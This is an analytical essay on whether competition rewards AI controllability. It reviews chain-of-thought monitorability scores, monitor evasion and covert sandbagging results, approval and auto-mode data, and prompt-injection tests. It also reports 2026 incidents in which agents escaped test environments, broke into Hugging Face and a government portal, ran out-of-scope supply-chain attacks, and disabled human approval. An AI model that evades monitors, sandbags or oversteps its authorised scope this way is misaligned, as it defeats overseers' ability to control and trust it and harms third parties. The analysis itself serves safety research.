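Some people argue that alignment is a form of capability and the market will reward it. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* cites the F-16, a fighter aircraft that grew out of unpopular design constraints and succeeded worldwide. Its closest example from AI is training on human feedback, an alignment technique that rival laboratories adopted. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* makes the same case with solar and wind power, which were once an expensive ideal and are now cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions.

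The success of training on human feedback supports part of the argument. Bai and colleagues found little reason to release a model without this training, because aligned models are easier to use. But the market rewarded models for doing what people ask, which is only one part of alignment. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT for toxic text, it wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

Buyers can reward alignment only where they can see it. Suppose a company tries a model on 200 tasks before buying it. If the model ignores instructions in one task out of 20, the company will almost certainly notice. If it sabotages one task in 10,000, the company has about a 2% chance of seeing it even once. A developer whose model handles ten million tasks a day would have about 1,000 sabotaged tasks daily, so it has more reason than any single buyer to look for them, though it still has to recognise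 them.

Removing a flaw from a model can be difficult even when researchers know that something is wrong. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* tested models with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Training removed the backdoor quickly when the trigger was known, but safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed at four of the five model sizes. A customer who never used the trigger would have no reason to prefer the repaired model, so a developer that paid for the repair would gain no sales from it.

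In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported similar problems with covert rule-breaking. Their training reduced such behaviour in o3 from 13% of test cases to 0.4%, but the trained model also recognised tests more often, which may explain part of the improvement. These rates don't show whether the training affected o3's other abilities. Even if it didn't, buyers would struggle to tell a real reduction in rule-breaking from better behaviour during tests.

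*Want to win the AGI race* makes a stronger version of the competitive argument. It suggests that society cares enough about safety that a company will be able to release a very advanced system only if it can align it. A developer that can't align its model might have to withhold it while a rival sells one. This would also reward work on rare failures, as long as somebody finds them before release.

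Developers can't yet count on that. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed in the security incidents. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find in advance. Chen and colleagues point out that rare or new failures often have no benchmark, so automated researchers have no score to improve.

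The comparisons with aircraft and energy are weakest on this point because neither has an equivalent of a defect that stays hidden throughout testing. An air force can measure how tightly a fighter turns, and a household can read the price of electricity on its bill. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* also credits deliberate research and policy support for making renewable power cheap, so its example depends on more than competition.

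## What published records show about the monitorability of deployed models

The experiments on readable reasoning mostly used small models, or models that researchers had altered for a test. The main evidence on deployed models comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model and what safeguards they added. Most of the published figures on monitorability come from OpenAI, which chose most of the tests and ran them on its own products.

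### Scores from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI set a baseline in 2025 with *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper behind its comparison of small and large models. GPT-5 Thinking, used as the monitor, performed substantially better with access to the chain of thought (CoT) than with access to actions alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so other developers can run the same tests.

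CoT controllability first appeared in an OpenAI system card with GPT-5.4 Thinking, in March 2026. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives an example of the test, in which a model has to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its CoT. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in 0.3% of 10,000-character CoTs, and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 0.2%. In one attempt, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had already used it, and then used it four more times.

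Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported very different scores. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

| Measure and conditions | Earlier models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CoT controllability, CoTs of 10,000 characters | GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.2%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.3% | No figure at this length |
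| CoT controllability, CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens | GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% | 60.9% |
| CoT controllability, UK AI Security Institute's test | GPT-5.6 Sol 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT capability, length of mathematics problem solved half the time | GPT-5.6 Sol 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The first two rows are not directly comparable, because they measure CoTs of different lengths (10,000 characters of English is about 2,500 tokens) and longer CoTs are harder to control. Length probably explains little of the gap, though. Going by the average relationship between length and compliance in OpenAI's earlier study, 0.3% compliance at 2,500 tokens would correspond to only about 0.4% at 1,000. This is a rough check, because individual models can differ from the average and the Astra figures cover only question-answering tasks. The third row shows how much the choice of test matters,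 since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1% on OpenAI's test and 48% on the UK institute's.

The last row measures what a model can do in a single forward pass. The UK institute gave models competition problems to solve without written reasoning, and rated each problem by how long it takes a person. Astra's figure is almost nine times Sol's. The institute cautioned that it had little time for testing and that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its result.

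Claude models started with higher CoT controllability than OpenAI's. The Decoder reports that scores in OpenAI's March study ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Business Standard gave the maximum as 15.4%. Among later Claude models, the larger Mythos class has usually shown more control over its CoT than the Opus class. But control has not risen steadily, since Claude Mythos Preview scored higher than the later Mythos 5.1 on one standard prompt.

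Much less has been published about the monitorability of Gemini. Google DeepMind has calculated opaque serial depth for its open Gemma models, but these calculations give an upper limit set by the architecture and don't test how well anyone can monitor Gemini in use. The UK institute's chart of capability without chain of thought includes neither Claude nor Gemini. Only OpenAI's models therefore have anything like a published record of monitorability over time.

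### The report about Astra's architecture

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI published Astra's system card, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance and would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim, the claim that this technique was recurrent depth came from one unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. Recurrent depth lets a model reuse some of its layers before it writes a token.

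Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, released in 2023, could do fairly little in one step, so the comparison suggests that Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that the model uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed it to the same statement.

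The statement sets a limit on how opaque Astra's architecture can be, but we can't tell from it how much the architecture changed from the previous model. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.8 times the depth of GPT-4. Astra could then have anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.5 times Sol's depth and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4. OpenAI would have made the architecture less opaque at the low end of that range, while the high end would be a larger increase than the slow growth Sheffield and colleagues found in open models over several years.

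Astra's much higher no-CoT score is consistent with Pachocki's claim. A model's depth limits how many steps it can take in sequence, but what it achieves with those steps depends on its training. Someone who knows the multiplication table needs fewer steps than someone who multiplies by repeated addition, and a better-trained model could have a similar advantage at the same depth.

### How far monitorability fell

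The system card confirmed the decline but did not establish its cause. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to compare three monitors: one that read only the chain of thought, one that saw only actions and final answers, and one that saw everything the model produced. OpenAI plotted the scores against the length of the text and did not combine them into a single number.

The monitor that read only the CoT did worse on Astra than on Sol at most CoT lengths, though the gap narrowed for longer CoTs. The monitor that saw everything also did significantly worse at most lengths. Only the monitor that saw actions and answers without the CoT did better on Astra. Part of that gain was real, because Astra's final answers acknowledged their influences more in two tests. In another test, the gain came from Astra concealing a violation less well than Sol did, which is little evidence of better intentions.

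Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter CoTs, including more that were empty or nearly empty. This can lower the score even if CoTs of the same length are as informative as before. In an invented example, a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour in long CoTs and 40% in short ones. If Sol writes long CoTs 80% of the time and Astra 40% of the time, the monitor catches 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 60% of Astra's.

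Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol even when their CoTs were equally long, both on tests of destructive actions and on medical questions to which the researchers had added a patient's opinion. The patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in its CoT looked independent of that opinion. The UK institute also found Astra's style more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. The institute could still generally follow Astra's reasoning, but had preliminary evidence that this became harder later in long tasks.

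The shift to shorter reasoning caused most of the loss in monitorability, and many customers would welcome it because short reasoning is cheaper and faster. A developer could recover some monitorability by having Astra think for longer, though the extra tokens would cost money and responses would take longer. OpenAI offers different levels of reasoning effort, and users who choose a low one for speed probably don't know that monitors perform worst at that setting.

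Monitoring is harder for outsiders, who usually see a summary of the chain of thought instead of the text itself. In the UK institute's tests, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. If that also happened in ordinary use, an outside monitor would have little reasoning to read, even when OpenAI's own monitors worked normally.

### Deliberate evasion

In the comparisons above, the models were not asked to hide anything. OpenAI also told models to misbehave and avoid detection, which tests their ability to do so rather than their tendency. It found Astra substantially better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the CoT. In one test, such a monitor caught 100% of attacks when Astra had not been told about it, fewer when Astra had been told, and fewer still when Astra was explicitly instructed to evade it.

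Monitors that also saw actions did much better:

- In a test of attacks on a decoy storage system, the monitor with the full record caught 100%.
- In a test of escaping from a restricted environment, Astra never evaded the full-record monitor.
- In simulated sabotage of OpenAI's own services, a sensitive monitor with the full record missed almost nothing, but OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to give an incident the highest priority, which is the level that alerts the security team.

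Astra also failed to conceal mathematical work that it couldn't do without a CoT. OpenAI concludes that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that require no written reasoning. This is somewhat too optimistic, because a CoT can help with a harmful task without containing anything suspicious.

Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, was a serious exception. OpenAI told both models to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, or about 64 fewer correct answers. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought flagged nearly 100% of the questions on which Sol had underperformed but fewer than 11% of those on which Astra had, a rate at which it would catch at most seven of 64.

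Even with the full record, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on these questions. It caught 2.1% of Astra's sandbagging on a software test when the model was trying to avoid detection. A deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake, whereas stealing a file involves a visible action. OpenAI acknowledges that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

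This weakness affects how to read other results in the same system card, because a model that is harder to monitor will look better behaved on any test that depends on a monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90% of cases, while Astra misbehaved 75 times and the monitor caught 60%. Astra would receive 45 flags to Sol's 90, half as many, even though it misbehaved only a quarter less often. These catch rates are invented, and the real monitors also saw the models' actions.

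Monitoring has also worked outside such tests. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's system first uses probes to detect patterns in a model's activations, then uses other models to examine its reasoning and tool use. When a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also tested the system on a replay of the July attack, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July and had improved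 its monitoring in response.

The decline continued with the next major release, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI reports that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of recognising evaluations. Monitors that see both the CoT and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

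### Two accounts of the cause

In September, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on preserving readable reasoning, gave the company's explanation for the decline. Gizmodo reports that he attributed it to greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture. He also ruled out direct training pressure on the chain of thought as a cause.

On 10 November, OpenAI published a broader study of how monitorability changes as developers build a model. It measured no-CoT capability and CoT controllability and examined four influences on them. Pachocki and Korbak co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent check on the September account.

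| Possible cause | OpenAI staff on Astra, September | OpenAI's general study, November |
|---|---|---|
| Greater capability | The cause | Better pretraining raises no-CoT capability |
| Architecture | Not the cause | Some changes raise no-CoT capability |
| Direct pressure on the CoT | Not the cause | Not one of the four influences it examined |
| Reinforcement learning | Not singled out | Can raise CoT controllability |
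| Training on model-generated data | Not singled out | Can raise CoT controllability |

In each account, more capable models tend to be harder to monitor. The November study measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next token. Models with lower perplexity could do more without a chain of thought, which fits Korbak's explanation.

OpenAI's figures on pretraining add some support. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, from the same newsletter, thezvi, reports that in these figures pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. If better pretraining raises what models can do without a chain of thought, monitoring should have become harder in roughly the period when it did. However, the researcher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern may be an artefact of measurement,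 and OpenAI admits that it had little text left over for testing.

The accounts of architecture differ but don't strictly contradict each other. Korbak's claim is about one model, whereas the November study describes what architectural changes can do in general. Both would be true if OpenAI used so little recurrence in Astra that the effect was negligible. But the study shows that architectural changes can't be presumed harmless in general.

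"Intelligence" and "architecture" may also not be separate causes. If recurrent depth helps a model predict text, it lowers perplexity, and the resulting loss of monitorability would count as an effect of capability. Suppose better data and more computation multiplied Astra's no-CoT score by 4.3 and looping doubled it, which together would produce the 8.6-fold increase that the UK institute measured. Someone could fairly call capability the main cause in this example, yet the score would have been half as high without the loops. To find the real proportions, OpenAI would have to compare two versions trained on the same data with the same computation, one with recurrence and one without.

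Sol and Astra are neighbouring generations, so the size of the jump suggests that something other than a gradual rise in capability caused it. Contamination of the test or the sudden improvement in pretraining could also explain it. There is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

It is also unclear how reinforcement learning affects CoT controllability. In OpenAI's March study it lowered controllability, by more than a factor of ten according to The Decoder, while the November study found that it can increase controllability. The training tasks may have changed between the two studies, for example towards ones with detailed instructions, but this is a guess.

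More control over its CoT doesn't necessarily make a model better at evading monitors. In some of the November study's tests, models with more control were no better at it, according to Inc. Russia. Korbak's September claim was about monitorability itself, while the November study measured only proxies for it, so the two accounts are partly about different things.

### Accidental grading of the CoT

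Some of the pressure on chains of thought at leading developers came from mistakes. OpenAI accidentally graded the chains of thought of GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 mini, but not those of GPT-5.5.

OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability from accidentally grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused. For example, if news of the incident had raised a reader's estimate of some risk from 5% to 10%, OpenAI's investigation would bring it back down to about 6%.

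Accidental grading is also unlikely to be the main cause of the later decline, given the dates. GPT-5.4 Thinking was affected and still controlled only 0.3% of its long CoTs. Controllability scores rose afterwards, including in GPT-5.5, which was unaffected. Accidental grading could still have had an indirect effect, because developers train new models partly on text written by older ones, and the November study found that such data can raise controllability. If an affected model had learned to make its CoT look acceptable, its successors might learn to do the same from its text. OpenAI's published results don't establish that this happened.

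Anthropic repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, including with Claude Mythos Preview, and this could be one reason Claude models had more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models did before Astra. But Claude models differ from OpenAI's in many other ways, and nobody has published a comparison of the same Claude model trained with and without the error.

These incidents look like errors rather than a strategy. OpenAI had a policy against what it did, published the failure, and is working on processes to prevent a repeat. A company that wanted unreadable reasoning for commercial reasons would have little reason to do any of this. Neither company has reported that the grading improved its models' performance, and without such a gain, competition would not select for it. The repeated errors suggest that the companies checked their training too little, possibly because of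 rushed schedules.

### What the record shows about competition

For the claim about competition to hold, a developer must know that a design weakens oversight, have a workable alternative, and reject that alternative because of competition. OpenAI meets the first condition. It published the decline in September and released another model in November that was better at evading CoT monitors in some tests. Gizmodo quotes a statement in the Astra system card that OpenAI "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but OpenAI did not say where the limit is. Because outsiders cannot check the limit, it does little to reassure competitors that OpenAI will hold back.

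It is much less clear whether OpenAI had a workable alternative, because it has not published what it gained from each choice. If recurrent depth cut the cost of running Astra by 40%, leaving it out might have meant losing customers to a cheaper rival. If it saved 2%, OpenAI could have kept the older architecture at little cost, and the decision would look more careless or indifferent than forced. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases. They also don't know what longer CoTs would cost for Astra, or how much performance OpenAI would lose by changing the reinforcement learning that raises controllability. No other leading developer has published such figures for its commercial models.

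There is even less evidence about motive. Inc. Russia lists a wish to save computation as one reason for the decline, but its supporting example is OpenAI's 2025 finding that a small model reasoning at length uses more computation than a larger one reasoning briefly. OpenAI's summary of the November study lists only technical influences.

Some of OpenAI's behaviour is evidence against the view that competition simply drives out oversight. It runs misalignment monitoring on all external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost", and it paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards. Customers probably wouldn't have noticed if the monitoring were missing. But OpenAI introduced these measures after the Hugging Face attack publicly showed what an unmonitored system could do. The monitoring may also be needed because the model's chain of thought has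 become less informative. A developer that saves money on reasoning and spends some of it on monitoring actions has changed how it oversees the model, and whether it ends up with less oversight depends on the task. The loss may be small for sabotage that requires visible actions, but it is large for sandbagging.

The strongest test would compare equally capable models from developers under different amounts of competitive pressure. Published records don't allow this comparison, because only OpenAI has a usable series and its models became more capable while competition continued. Monitorability also did not fall steadily within that series. CoT controllability was close to zero through GPT-5.4 and rose sharply in the next few models, although competition was already intense before the rise. Competition could have contributed to the sudden change by speeding up pretraining or by making recurrent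 depth attractive, but the timing alone doesn't favour either explanation.

Selection would also require other developers to copy the design. Fortune reports that several safety experts worried more about such copying than about Astra itself, because rivals might extend the technique until the reasoning was completely opaque. Outsiders could see copying only if developers disclosed their architectures, and competition gives them a reason not to. When Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining figures, he wrote that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but he decided that shared safety measures mattered more. A developer can therefore disclose sensitive information despite a race. But unlike pretraining scores, which show how good a model is, a description of the architecture would show rivals how to build one.

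## How far agents are allowed to act without approval

A developer can also give up control by letting a model work longer between approvals, which requires no change to its architecture or training. The time this saves is easy to estimate.

### What an approval costs

Suppose an agent needs 40 minutes to update a company's website and asks for permission 20 times. Someone watching the screen answers each request in 30 seconds, while someone busy with other work takes six minutes to notice and reply.

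| Arrangement | Delay from approvals | Total time | Total time with an agent twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 approvals, person watching | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 20 approvals, person busy | 120 minutes | 160 minutes | 140 minutes |
| 2 approvals, person busy | 12 minutes | 52 minutes | 32 minutes |
| No approvals | None | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |

If a person watches the agent work, approvals are quick, but the person is occupied for the whole 50 minutes. If the person is busy with other work, the task takes four times as long as it would without approvals, and seven times as long once the agent doubles its speed. As models improve, approvals therefore take up a larger share of the total time, even if people answer as fast as before. Most of the waiting can be avoided without full autonomy. Asking only twice, once about the plan and once about the result, saves 108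 of the 120 minutes spent waiting.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern expects AI agents to outcompete "tool AI" for economic reasons. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's 2011 proposal that developers build tool AI. A tool works out the best action and shows it to the user, while an agent also carries it out. Gwern expects tools to lose partly because the person becomes the slowest step. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, improving the program can at most halve that time. A firm might then prefer an agent even if it is worse in other respects.

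Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect and how long to work on a problem. An agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so it should never do worse, though Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has learned when not to act. This second argument is less relevant to approvals, because many of Gwern's examples of useful agency happen inside the computation, such as a network choosing which part of its input to focus on. A model can do all of that and still need approval before sending an email.

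Human checks may also stop being useful. Gwern describes chess contests in which people played with the help of programs. At first the people improved on the programs' choices, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided the games. If human approval no longer improves agents' decisions either, removing it would reduce safety only slightly.

### Designs that limit or avoid action

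In a 2019 report, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed getting general capability from many specialised AI services, each acting within a bounded task, instead of from one agent with broad goals. One service might design a bridge, another check the design and a third estimate the price, while people decide whether to build it.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several colleagues proposed a stricter design called "Scientist AI". One part forms theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system has no goals and takes no actions. It could also serve as a guardrail for an agent, estimating how likely the agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high.

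Neither proposal came with a test against a working agent, so the performance penalty is unknown. The guardrail looks the most competitive because it would replace the human approver rather than the agent. If each check took two seconds, 20 checks would add 40 seconds to the website task.

A successful non-agentic design wouldn't stop others from building agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that people could probably use the same methods to build misaligned agents, but that this is true of alignment research in general and is no reason to abandon it. The post quotes Drexler as saying he takes the importance of concerns about agents for granted. Bounded services would still need customers who prefer them or rules that favour them.

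### How people use approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. The median turn, or stretch of work before the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, roughly one in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that rising capability was not the only cause. Experienced users were probably also becoming more willing to leave the agent alone.

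New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so Anthropic concludes that they had changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising it. That is plausible, but an interruption may come too late if the agent has already deleted something.

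In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are based on Claude's classifications, which relied on limited information about each customer's system. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would still take four irreversible ones.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced approval of each action with auto mode as the default for most Claude Code subscribers. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly by how carelessly people approve permission requests. Users accepted 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

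The company also paid 1,053 testers to work on programming tasks and replaced one permission request per session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but 5% after 50 or more requests.

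The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

The experiment compared the classifier with a tiresome form of human approval. People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks less often about larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may have rejected many plans because of taste rather than danger, but they were evidently reading them.

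Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. These customers chose the mode, so they may have been more productive anyway. If the company's figures are roughly right, approving every action was slow and ineffective, so Anthropic gained speed while giving up little control. In that case, even a developer with no rivals would have had good reason to make the change.

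Anthropic also used control as a selling point against OpenAI. It commissioned tests in which web pages and other material contained hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the automatic review mode of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Even with permission checks off, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Claude models, so most of the difference came from the models rather than auto mode. The comparison is still evidence that developers compete on forms of control that buyers understand.

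### What developers disclose

Buyers can compare controls only if developers describe them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries. Nine agents had published capability scores, but only four had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

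The amount of control varied by product. Programming agents asked for approval before editing files or running commands, while some browser agents asked only before risky steps such as payments. Many agents for business workflows ran without human involvement once a customer had set them up. Developers of 20 agents documented a way to pause or stop them. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four other agents, even though these could act by themselves.

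Perplexity's Comet browser was one of the most autonomous products, but it had little safety information. Once a user had given Comet a task, the user had no easy way to intervene. This fits the idea that a company can sell an autonomous agent without proving that it is safe. But undocumented safeguards may exist, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments on their entries. The index also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether competition made agents more autonomous.

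### When reviewers can't keep up

Programmers normally check each other's pull requests before adding them to a product, which is a form of approval after the work is done. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened to these checks at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

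| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI in their preferred estimate, because some of the growth occurred across the whole company, whether or not people used the tools. Most companies may see a smaller increase, since this one did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new codebases.

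The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. People reviewed more code than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). The company relied on AI reviewers rather than slowing down to the speed of its human reviewers, and later began approving some changes automatically.

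This didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers had to undo stayed about the same, although that measure misses slow problems such as code that nobody understands. The company lost little if AI review is good enough, but the official target would not have revealed a problem with it, because the target counted merged pull requests, not the quality of review.

The target shows how pressure to produce more can weaken human oversight without anyone deciding to weaken it. It is less clear whether rivalry created that pressure. A company with no competitors would also want the same staff to produce twice as much software, and He and colleagues don't trace the target to any competitor's actions.

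### Agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, agents escaped their developers' control. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running without their usual guardrails. OpenAI had expected an isolated test environment to contain them, but they got out through a software flaw. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

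The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own tests. According to Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, it found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some against real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the institute partly attributed these actions to very hard tasks and to setup errors that sometimes led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But in some runs the agents broke the limits even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

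These failures are weak evidence that the market selects against controllable designs, because the organisations had tried to confine the agents but made mistakes. But the failures do show that neither of the two leading developers could rely on its agents to stay within their limits.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in a later simulation, Astra completed an out-of-scope attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The institute had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. Clearer instructions seem to help, but Astra still completed attacks occasionally after the institute rewrote them to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

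Astra often requested permission before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An approval step gives no control when nobody reads the request, and less control when a user accepts 97% of requests out of habit.

OpenAI's tests seem to contradict the institute's. OpenAI says Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and Astra received about half as many serious flags in the company's simulation of internal programming tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes one of the flagged cases, in which Astra switched off the requirement for a person to approve each action and then scheduled an automated job.

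Both results could be right. OpenAI simulated ordinary programming work, while the institute set hacking exercises. Astra may behave better on routine tasks and worse when given a difficult goal. A company that tests Astra on routine work before buying it would then see only the improvement.

### Pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI also accepted delays to regain control. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. In the meantime, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service the company had left partly connected. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without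 Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found more weaknesses.

The pause itself set OpenAI back little, since eleven days is only 3% of a year. But OpenAI also cut its most advanced models off from the internet during training, and says it will keep them offline until it has adequate safeguards. They now practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. This restriction has outlasted the pause, and it could set OpenAI back more if stored pages prepare agents poorly for the live web.

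In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. This is the clearest case of a leading developer rejecting a finished model because it was too hard to control. OpenAI did sell GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model of the same generation.

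Customers had to wait until 17 November for a better Astra. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that rivals had by then overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some measures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on some programming tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was cheaper per token at launch. On a broad index of capability, Fable 5.2 scores 65, the new GPT-6.2 Astra 62, Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and the older Astra about 57. Holding back GPT-6.1 therefore left OpenAI with a weaker product for some weeks, but its next release put it back ahead of Google on that index.

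Scandal explains the timing of these decisions well. The pause came directly after a breach, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra when the company's agents were already in the news. In the two-developer game, the incidents would have raised OpenAI's estimate of r, the added risk of an accident, or of c, the loss from one. This effect may fade as news coverage declines. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with better results, fewer tokens and lower prices rather than the fault that had held back the previous version.

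Another explanation is commercial, and it would still apply after the scandal has passed. A business can't safely leave an agent alone with its files if the agent exceeds its instructions or misreports its work. Staying within its instructions makes an agent more useful as well as more controllable, so buyers could favor agents that do. Competition would then select for controllability, at least where customers notice failures. Developers could still neglect rarer failures, especially as their models become harder to monitor.

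The decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic also suggest that competition affects some controls more than others. In the same months that OpenAI cut training off from the internet, Anthropic extended auto mode from Claude Code to most of its apps. Both companies kept automated controls, but Anthropic dropped the control that required a person to respond every few minutes. Competition may therefore push developers to drop human approval of each action while keeping other controls. How much control remains depends on how well the automated checks work.

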